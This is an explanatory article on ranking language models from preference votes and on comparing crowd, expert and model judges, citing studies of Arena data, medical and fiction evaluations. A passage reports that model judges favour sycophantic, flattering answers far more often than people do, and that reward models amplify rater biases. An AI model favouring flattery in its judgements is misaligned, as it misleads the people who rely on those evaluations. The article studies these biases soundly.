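A Bradley–Terry ranking does not show the cycle. In the pool with 40% English speakers, the average win rates are 62% for model 1, 50% for model 2 and 38% for model 3. Model 3 comes last, although 56% of people prefer it to model 1, which comes first.

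The Bradley–Terry ranking also depends on which other models take part. Suppose the developer of model 3 enters an identical copy. Model 3 beats model 1 but loses to model 2, so the copy lowers model 1's average win rate to 56% and raises model 2's to 60%, which puts model 2 first. The maximal lottery splits model 3's probability of 5/11 between the two copies and leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged. This is useful on a leaderboard where developers enter many versions of the same model.

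Maximal lotteries don't necessarily protect minorities, though. In the divided population that Haghtalab and colleagues describe, model a beats every other model 60–40, so the maximal lottery always chooses it, and 40% of people always get the model they like least. A small change in the population can also change the result abruptly. In the language example, the lottery chooses model 1 every time when 51% of people speak English, but chooses models 1 and 3 about half of the time each when 49% do.

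### Protecting the worst-served group

Khalaf and colleagues introduce robust lotteries to deal with both problems. The evaluator decides how far the groups' shares of the population might differ from their shares in the data, and the method finds the lottery with the best worst-case result within that range. At the widest range, any group could be the whole population, so the lottery protects whichever group it serves worst.

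In the language example, a lottery does worst among English speakers against model 1, with a margin of −0.6(1 − p₁). Among Spanish speakers, a lottery that mostly selects model 1 does worst against model 3, with a margin of −0.6(p₁ − p₂). Choosing model 3 improves neither margin, so p₃ = 0 and p₂ = 1 − p₁. The worse of the two margins is highest when they are equal, at p₁ = 2/3 and p₂ = 1/3. Both are then −0.2, or a 40% win rate.

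| Choice | Worst win rate among English speakers | Worst win rate among Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 every time | 50% | 20% |
| 5/11, 1/11, 5/11 | 34% | 39% |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 40% | 40% |

The 50% is model 1's tie with itself. The robust lottery doubles the Spanish speakers' worst result and lowers the English speakers' by 10 points. Oddly, it chooses model 2 a third of the time, although 80% of people in each group prefer model 1 to model 2. This is because model 1 does badly against model 3 among Spanish speakers, while model 2 does well against it. A robust lottery guards against losing badly to a rival, which does not always mean choosing the model people prefer.

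Khalaf and colleagues applied both methods to 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models, grouped by the language of the prompt. About 71% of the votes were on English prompts, and the rest on Polish, Russian and Chinese ones. The maximal lottery selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers protected the worst-served language group, the lottery was split among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

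They computed the lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest. Stronger protection raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it modestly in the best-served one. The same happened when they grouped raters by ethnicity in votes on 15 models from HUMAINE, Prolific's demographically balanced leaderboard. On the Arena data, the gap between the lottery's win rates on the votes used to compute it and on the remaining votes also shrank from about 6 points to 2, so the method seems to make the result less dependent on chance.

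The evidence that language groups disagree about particular models is much weaker. Khalaf and colleagues report that, for the most disputed pairs of models, two votes drawn at random come from language groups with opposite majorities 42–47% of the time. The most disputed pair is Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, but that comparison rests on 54 English, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese votes. A 3–2 majority among the Chinese votes would count as much as a 5–0 majority. Among 253 pairs, chance alone could produce some apparent reversals like this. Some of the real reversals may also occur because a model writes poor Polish, rather than because Polish speakers have different tastes.

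### Testing one score per model on Arena

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts how often one model will beat another from their results against other models, and researchers can check this prediction without knowing who voted. In the divided population, the prediction is wrong. Model a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, so the formula predicts that a will beat c 69% of the time, but only 60% of people prefer a to c.

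Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, checked this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. For unrelated models, head-to-head results almost exactly matched those implied by their results against shared opponents. For related models, head-to-head votes were more one-sided than implied. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes that picked a winner, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

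The researchers measured the effect as a multiplier on the log-odds of winning. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, though less conclusively.

One explanation is that closely related models differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently. The same pattern could arise if voters disagree about features that related models share, and Bakshi and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations with Arena's data. Their correction for the pattern barely changed the leaderboard, mainly because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The average model moved by 2.2 points, and none moved by more than 8.

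The order on Arena is therefore a good summary of the pooled votes, and a crowd like the divided population would have failed the test. But a good fit doesn't show that voters agree. If half the voters favour A over B by 60–40 and the other half favour B over A by 60–40, the pooled vote is even, and equal scores for A and B fit it perfectly.

### The case for a single ranking

A single ranking is easy to read and needs far less data than the alternatives. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, so Arena's 9.2 million text votes average about 100 per pair, or about 10 per pair in each of ten equal groups. The Bradley–Terry model has to estimate only 427 numbers and can use every vote. Khalaf and colleagues, who needed a margin for each pair in each group, kept only 23 of the 53 models in their Arena data.

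With so few votes, methods that allow cycles will find false ones. If three models are equally good, the majority in each pair is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Forcing the models into one order removes these cycles. *Who can we trust?* (2026) offers some support for doing so. When language models judged summaries, Bradley–Terry rankings usually agreed with human judgements better than simple averages of the judges' probabilities did. This result doesn't show how the method treats human raters with opposed tastes.

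Separate rankings can also make disagreement look larger than it is. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes that picked a winner, and argue that the overall ranking hides coherent groups with conflicting preferences. They report that 72% of these votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. A 64–36 split on every pair would give the same figure, and that split could occur even if all voters had the same tastes, because the model with the better answer can vary from prompt to prompt.

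Moondra and colleagues also found that five rankings, fitted to groups defined by language and task, could together account for over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counted if any of the five rankings gave its winner a high enough probability. Even with five random rankings, at least one would rank the winner above the loser 97% of the time. Some groups had as few as 50 votes for up to 52 models, and the researchers tested each ranking on the votes they had used to fit it, so confident predictions were easy to get. Language may well matter, but these figures are poor evidence of how much. The researchers acknowledge that among Italian creative-writing votes, the method ranked four models in order although nobody had compared two of them with either of the other two.

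The strongest practical argument for a single ranking is that many decisions have a single outcome. A company that needs one default model could use a four-way lottery only by assigning users to models at random, which would give some users a model they like less.

### Whose preferences count

Each rule answers a question about fairness that the votes themselves can't settle.

| Rule | Whose preferences count |
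|---|---|
| Majority vote on each item | The larger side's, however narrow its lead |
| One Bradley–Terry score | Every vote equally, so groups and topics with more votes have more influence |
| Maximal lottery | The pooled majority's in each pair, with cycles settled by the size of the margins |
| Robust lottery | Mainly those of the worst-served group, among the groups the evaluator has defined |
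| Locally stable ranking | Those of any group larger than 1/k of users that prefers the same missing model to the whole top k |

Counting every vote equally lets the most active users decide what the ranking measures. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that about 30% of prompts in a public Arena dataset concerned programming and AI development. More than 1,000 prompts were greetings such as "hi there", and users still picked a winner in 79% of those, often between nearly identical replies. The researchers built a tool that lets readers choose which kinds of prompt count and by how much. A hospital could give medical questions more weight, though it would have fewer votes to rely on.

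Robust lotteries depend on the evaluator's choice of groups. Protecting language groups does nothing for people who want short answers if they are a minority in every language. Local stability also covers groups the evaluator did not choose, but only those above a certain size. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) objects that both methods combine votes from different contexts into one overall result, and proposes a separate lottery for each context.

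The best rule therefore depends on what the evaluator will do with the result. If a company will offer a single model to everyone and cares about average satisfaction, a Bradley–Terry ranking is a reasonable guide, provided the votes come from the right mix of people and prompts. If it will let users choose from three models, local stability is a better standard. In the divided population, offering a, b and f would give everyone their favourite model, while offering the top three by score would leave out the favourite of 40% of people.

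## Experts and model judges as alternatives to a larger crowd

No rule for combining votes can remove a bias that nearly all voters share. An evaluator can instead use experts, who may notice mistakes that ordinary voters miss, or model judges, which are cheap enough to rate every answer. Either change helps only if the new judges neither share the crowd's biases nor bring worse ones.

### Arena's voters and experts

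In 2024, Chiang and colleagues compared Arena's crowd with experts. They randomly sampled battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models, and had graduate students at Berkeley judge the same answers. The students did not know which model wrote which answer, and they looked up factual claims with a search engine.

| Judges compared | Agreement, Llama-2-13B battles | Rough kappa | Agreement, GPT-3.5-Turbo battles | Rough kappa |
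|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | −0.07 | 73.8% | 0.20 |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 0.18 | 83.1% | 0.42 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 0.51 | 79.4% | 0.16 |

The kappas are far below the raw agreement because GPT-4-Turbo won so often. They are estimated from each judge's overall win rates, with every verdict counted as a win or a loss, so ties could change them. In the Llama battles, the experts agreed with each other much better than with the crowd, but in the GPT-3.5 battles, the second expert agreed with the crowd more often than with the first expert.

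Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the crowd and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked false claims. The experts favoured GPT-4-Turbo in 82.5% to 89.4% of battles, compared with 76.3% to 81.2% for the crowd. Random mistakes would produce this pattern, since they pull win rates towards 50%. The comparison therefore supports the claim that experts make fewer random mistakes more strongly than the claim that they remove a shared bias.

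Each expert judgement took three to five minutes. At four minutes each, Arena's 9.2 million text votes would take about 616,000 hours, or roughly 300 years of full-time work.

### Medical answers

Whether an evaluation needs experts depends on what the raters have to judge. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared answers from physicians and ChatGPT to 70 real questions about drug treatment. All three preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. The expert also found errors in 17% of the physicians' answers, compared with 6% and 7% for the others.

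The beginner would have been good enough to decide which source was better, but not to estimate how often ChatGPT was wrong. The advanced evaluator found fewer errors in ChatGPT's answers than the beginner did. There was apparently only one evaluator at each level, so some of the difference between levels may come from how strict each person was.

Laypeople and professionals may also want different things from an answer. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, young people rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant and useful than answers written by health professionals, while professionals who rated the answers found no significant difference. However, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

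Experts also disagree on questions that have a correct answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged whether answers from five language models were correct. Even with a reference answer to consult, their average pairwise kappa was only 0.612. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were. Using one physician per answer would therefore have made the results quite noisy.

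### Fiction

In creative writing, experts and general readers can have opposite preferences. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

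In one condition the models received only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on an author's complete works. The table shows how often readers judged the AI passage to be better written. The first column of percentages is calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | Chose AI, instructions only | Kappa | Chose AI, fine-tuned | Kappa |
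|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |

Recruiting more general readers would not have brought the first result closer to the experts' view. If each reader independently picks the AI passage 57% of the time, a majority of 101 readers picks it more than 90% of the time. The experts also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. If kappa is treated as the correlation between two readers, three experts are about as reliable as 24 general readers by the Spearman–Brown formula, although the two panels would be measuring different preferences.

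*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers an explanation for such conflicts. It found one cluster of mostly lay readers, who put more weight on readability and rich language, and another of mostly experts, who cared more about how a story develops its themes and emotions. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a lay judge of imitations of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences, asked why one passage's sentences were "so unbearably long". That is a good reason to mark the passage down when measuring what people enjoy reading, but a mistake when measuring fidelity to Wallace's style.

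Experts have their own shared tastes. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the expert readers had also written the human passages. Nobody judged their own work, but they may have favoured habits that writing programmes teach. They tended to reject passages that an AI detector flagged, and clichés accounted for about 16% of the association between being flagged and being rejected. Fine-tuning made the AI passages much harder to detect, and the experts then chose them slightly more often than the human ones. This suggests that the experts were objecting to features of the text rather than to machine authorship itself.

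### Model judges on stories and facts

Model judges can have much stronger shared preferences than people. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* compared people with model judges on 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story from a reasoning model and one from a non-reasoning model by the same company. Seven English and psychology students gave 55.2% of their votes to the reasoning models. A group of model judges graded each story separately for qualities such as empathy and engagement, and the reasoning model's story got the higher average grade in 98.3% of pairs.

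The first figure is a share of individual votes and the second is a share of combined verdicts, but this difference explains little of the gap. If each vote had a 55.2% chance of going to the reasoning model, a majority of seven would choose it about 61% of the time. Readers and model judges also sometimes preferred different models. Readers gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only 42.9% of votes against its non-reasoning counterpart, while the model judges chose it in 95% of pairs.

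These judges had passed an earlier check, in which their scores correlated at 0.64 with people's average ratings of an older set of stories. Those stories varied more in quality, and a judge that can tell good stories from bad ones may still be poor at choosing between two good ones.

Style explains some of the preference. The model judges gave higher grades to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences averaged 6.5 words fewer than those of GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model it was compared with. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length, so something else must also have mattered. The study tested only one way of building a judge, and its readers agreed with one another hardly more than chance. This low agreement makes the readers' 55.2% imprecise, but the judges' near-unanimity is still not a good summary of the readers' views.

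How well model judges match human judgements varies widely by task. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment on expectations, the model judge's correlation with the average of three human graders was 0.58 for recreating an image, but only 0.17 for messages to a recruiter and 0.16 for funny acronyms. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models on people's writing preferences. The best picked the preferred English text 68.7% of the time, while a reward model trained for such judgements reached 81.8%. OpenAI's o3 picked the preferred text in 72.0% of poetry pairs but only 21.7% of scriptwriting pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

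Model judges do better on factual answers. In the German medical study by Philipp and colleagues, the best of nine model judges had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for a physician against the others. However, four of the five models that had also written answers rated their own more favourably than unrelated models did. The physicians could decline to judge when they lacked the expertise, and did so more often on harder questions. Seven of the nine models declined in at most 0.51% of cases, which was little help in deciding when a physician should check their work.

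### Changing one feature at a time

Controlled rewrites of answers can show which features models overrate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of reward models and model judges.

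Across all the features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some conflict is inevitable because a majority of three people is noisy. If people in general split 60–40 on every pair, two separate panels of three would disagree with each other about 46% of the time.

Model judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Reward models' preferences conflicted with people's more than 50% of the time for vague answers and for jargon, but only about 15% of the time for lists, which people also liked.

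Human ratings may be the source of some of these biases. In a sample of the data used to train the reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. Replacing raters with a model trained on their votes can therefore strengthen a slight tendency in those votes.

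Labels that leave the answer itself unchanged can also affect model judges. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, attached notes to answers and had seven language models grade them from 1 to 10. The grades from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the judges they examined most closely, changed as follows:

| Added to the answer | Change in average grade |
|---|---|
| Most previous reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
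| The author is an extremist | −0.94 |
| Its claims lack citations | −0.79 |
| Nobody has reviewed this AI output | −0.57 |
| It has been carefully revised | +0.77 |

All seven judges lowered their grades for negative changes of this kind, GPT-4.1 by 0.36 points on average and the others by more. Human raters hardly reacted, giving four kinds of note or citation marker average ratings between 2.96 and 3.04 on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality.

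This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. The human raters compared the two versions directly and could see that the answer was the same in both, whereas the models graded each version alone. The human raters were also all computer science graduate students, and only three rated each pair. A fairer test would show people one version at a time. Until then, evaluators can remove such notes before a model grades the answer.

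### Panels of model judges

Combining judges from different companies might seem likely to cancel out their biases. But the nine model judges in Kohli's study, which counted as only about two independent ones, came from seven model families. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391 on the main dataset, so the effective number was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine panel members were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the panel's effective number of independent judges above about 2.6 (1/0.391).

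Choosing judges from different companies did little to help, and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective number of judges to 1.94. The effective number was 1.99 on a separate test in which the judges chose the better of two answers. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one unstable method, which did better than that on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another.

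Some of these shared errors may be reasonable labels that differed from the human majority. But ambiguity is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Larger panels have the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 model judges supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on the same kind of data. The panel reproduced the full spread of human opinion, such as a 60–30–10 split between three labels, about as well as two to four people drawn at random.

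More capable models may still share preferences that readers don't. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared which sentences readers and models picked from documents. In a typical document, each reader or model picked 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers had 4.1 picks in common and two models had 8.7, while random picking would give 2.8. More capable models agreed more with readers, but only up to the level at which readers agreed with each other. Agreement between models kept rising past that level.

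Some shared errors may come from information the judges lacked. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that model judges erred in the same direction when a grade depended on the raters' conventions, such as comparing an essay with other learners' essays. Clearer instructions might help in such cases, although the study could not separate the effect of missing information from that of shared training.

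### Crowd, expert or model

Each kind of judge has a different main weakness.

| | Crowd | Experts | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per vote | High, often several minutes of skilled work | Very low |
| Noise | High per vote, but averages out | Often lower, but panels are small | Low if the settings are fixed |
| Shared bias | Length, confident tone, flattery | Professional standards and tastes | Style, flattery and labels, often shared across companies |
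| Coverage of a population | Good if the evaluator recruits for it | Poor | Poor, even with many models |

A few experts who check claims probably judge factual correctness better than a large crowd that doesn't. Experts are a poor substitute for a crowd in measuring what the public prefers, because their agreement may reflect training that most users lack. Model judges are most useful where people have already tested them on the same kind of task and on answers of similar quality.

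### Combining them

An evaluator can save experts' time by using more of them only where they disagree. Philipp and colleagues had two physicians rate most questions and added a third when the two disagreed on at least one answer. All ten physicians rated the other 200 questions. This took about 9,200 question ratings plus the tie-breaks, compared with 38,000 if all ten had rated every question. The method would not catch a mistake that the first two physicians shared.

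Model judges could handle the easy cases in a similar way and pass the rest to people. In Kohli's main dataset, the nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on about 29 of those. If people had judged the other 681 perfectly, accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 97%. That figure is a best case because the human majority also defined the correct answers. The approach would save only about a third of the human work.

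People can also judge a random sample to correct a model judge's average. Suppose a model judge prefers model A on 70% of 10,000 prompts. People then judge 400 of those prompts and prefer A on 58%, while the model judge prefers it on 71% of the same 400. The corrected estimate is

70% + (58% − 71%) = 57%

The method is a simple form of prediction-powered inference. It removes the model judge's average bias relative to those people, but it doesn't always save much human work. With unlimited model verdicts and the best weighting, the fraction of human judgements saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the model's verdicts and the human ones. For the correlations that Morabito and colleagues found, the saving would be about a third on the image task and 2–3% on the two writing tasks. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can save more than half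 of the human labels when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This retraining reduces only biases that someone has already identified.

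Li and colleagues instead took small panels of the most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with judges that were individually weaker but repeated fewer of the other members' mistakes. The new panels' errors were 25–56% more diverse, and their accuracy was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points higher. The researchers needed human labels to find these panels, so the method reduces human work but doesn't eliminate it.

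All of these designs keep the biases of the people whose judgements serve as the standard. If the 400 people in the example overrate long answers, the corrected 57% will include that bias. An evaluator should therefore spend the human budget on experts who check facts if the goal is to measure correctness, or on a representative sample if the goal is to measure public preference.
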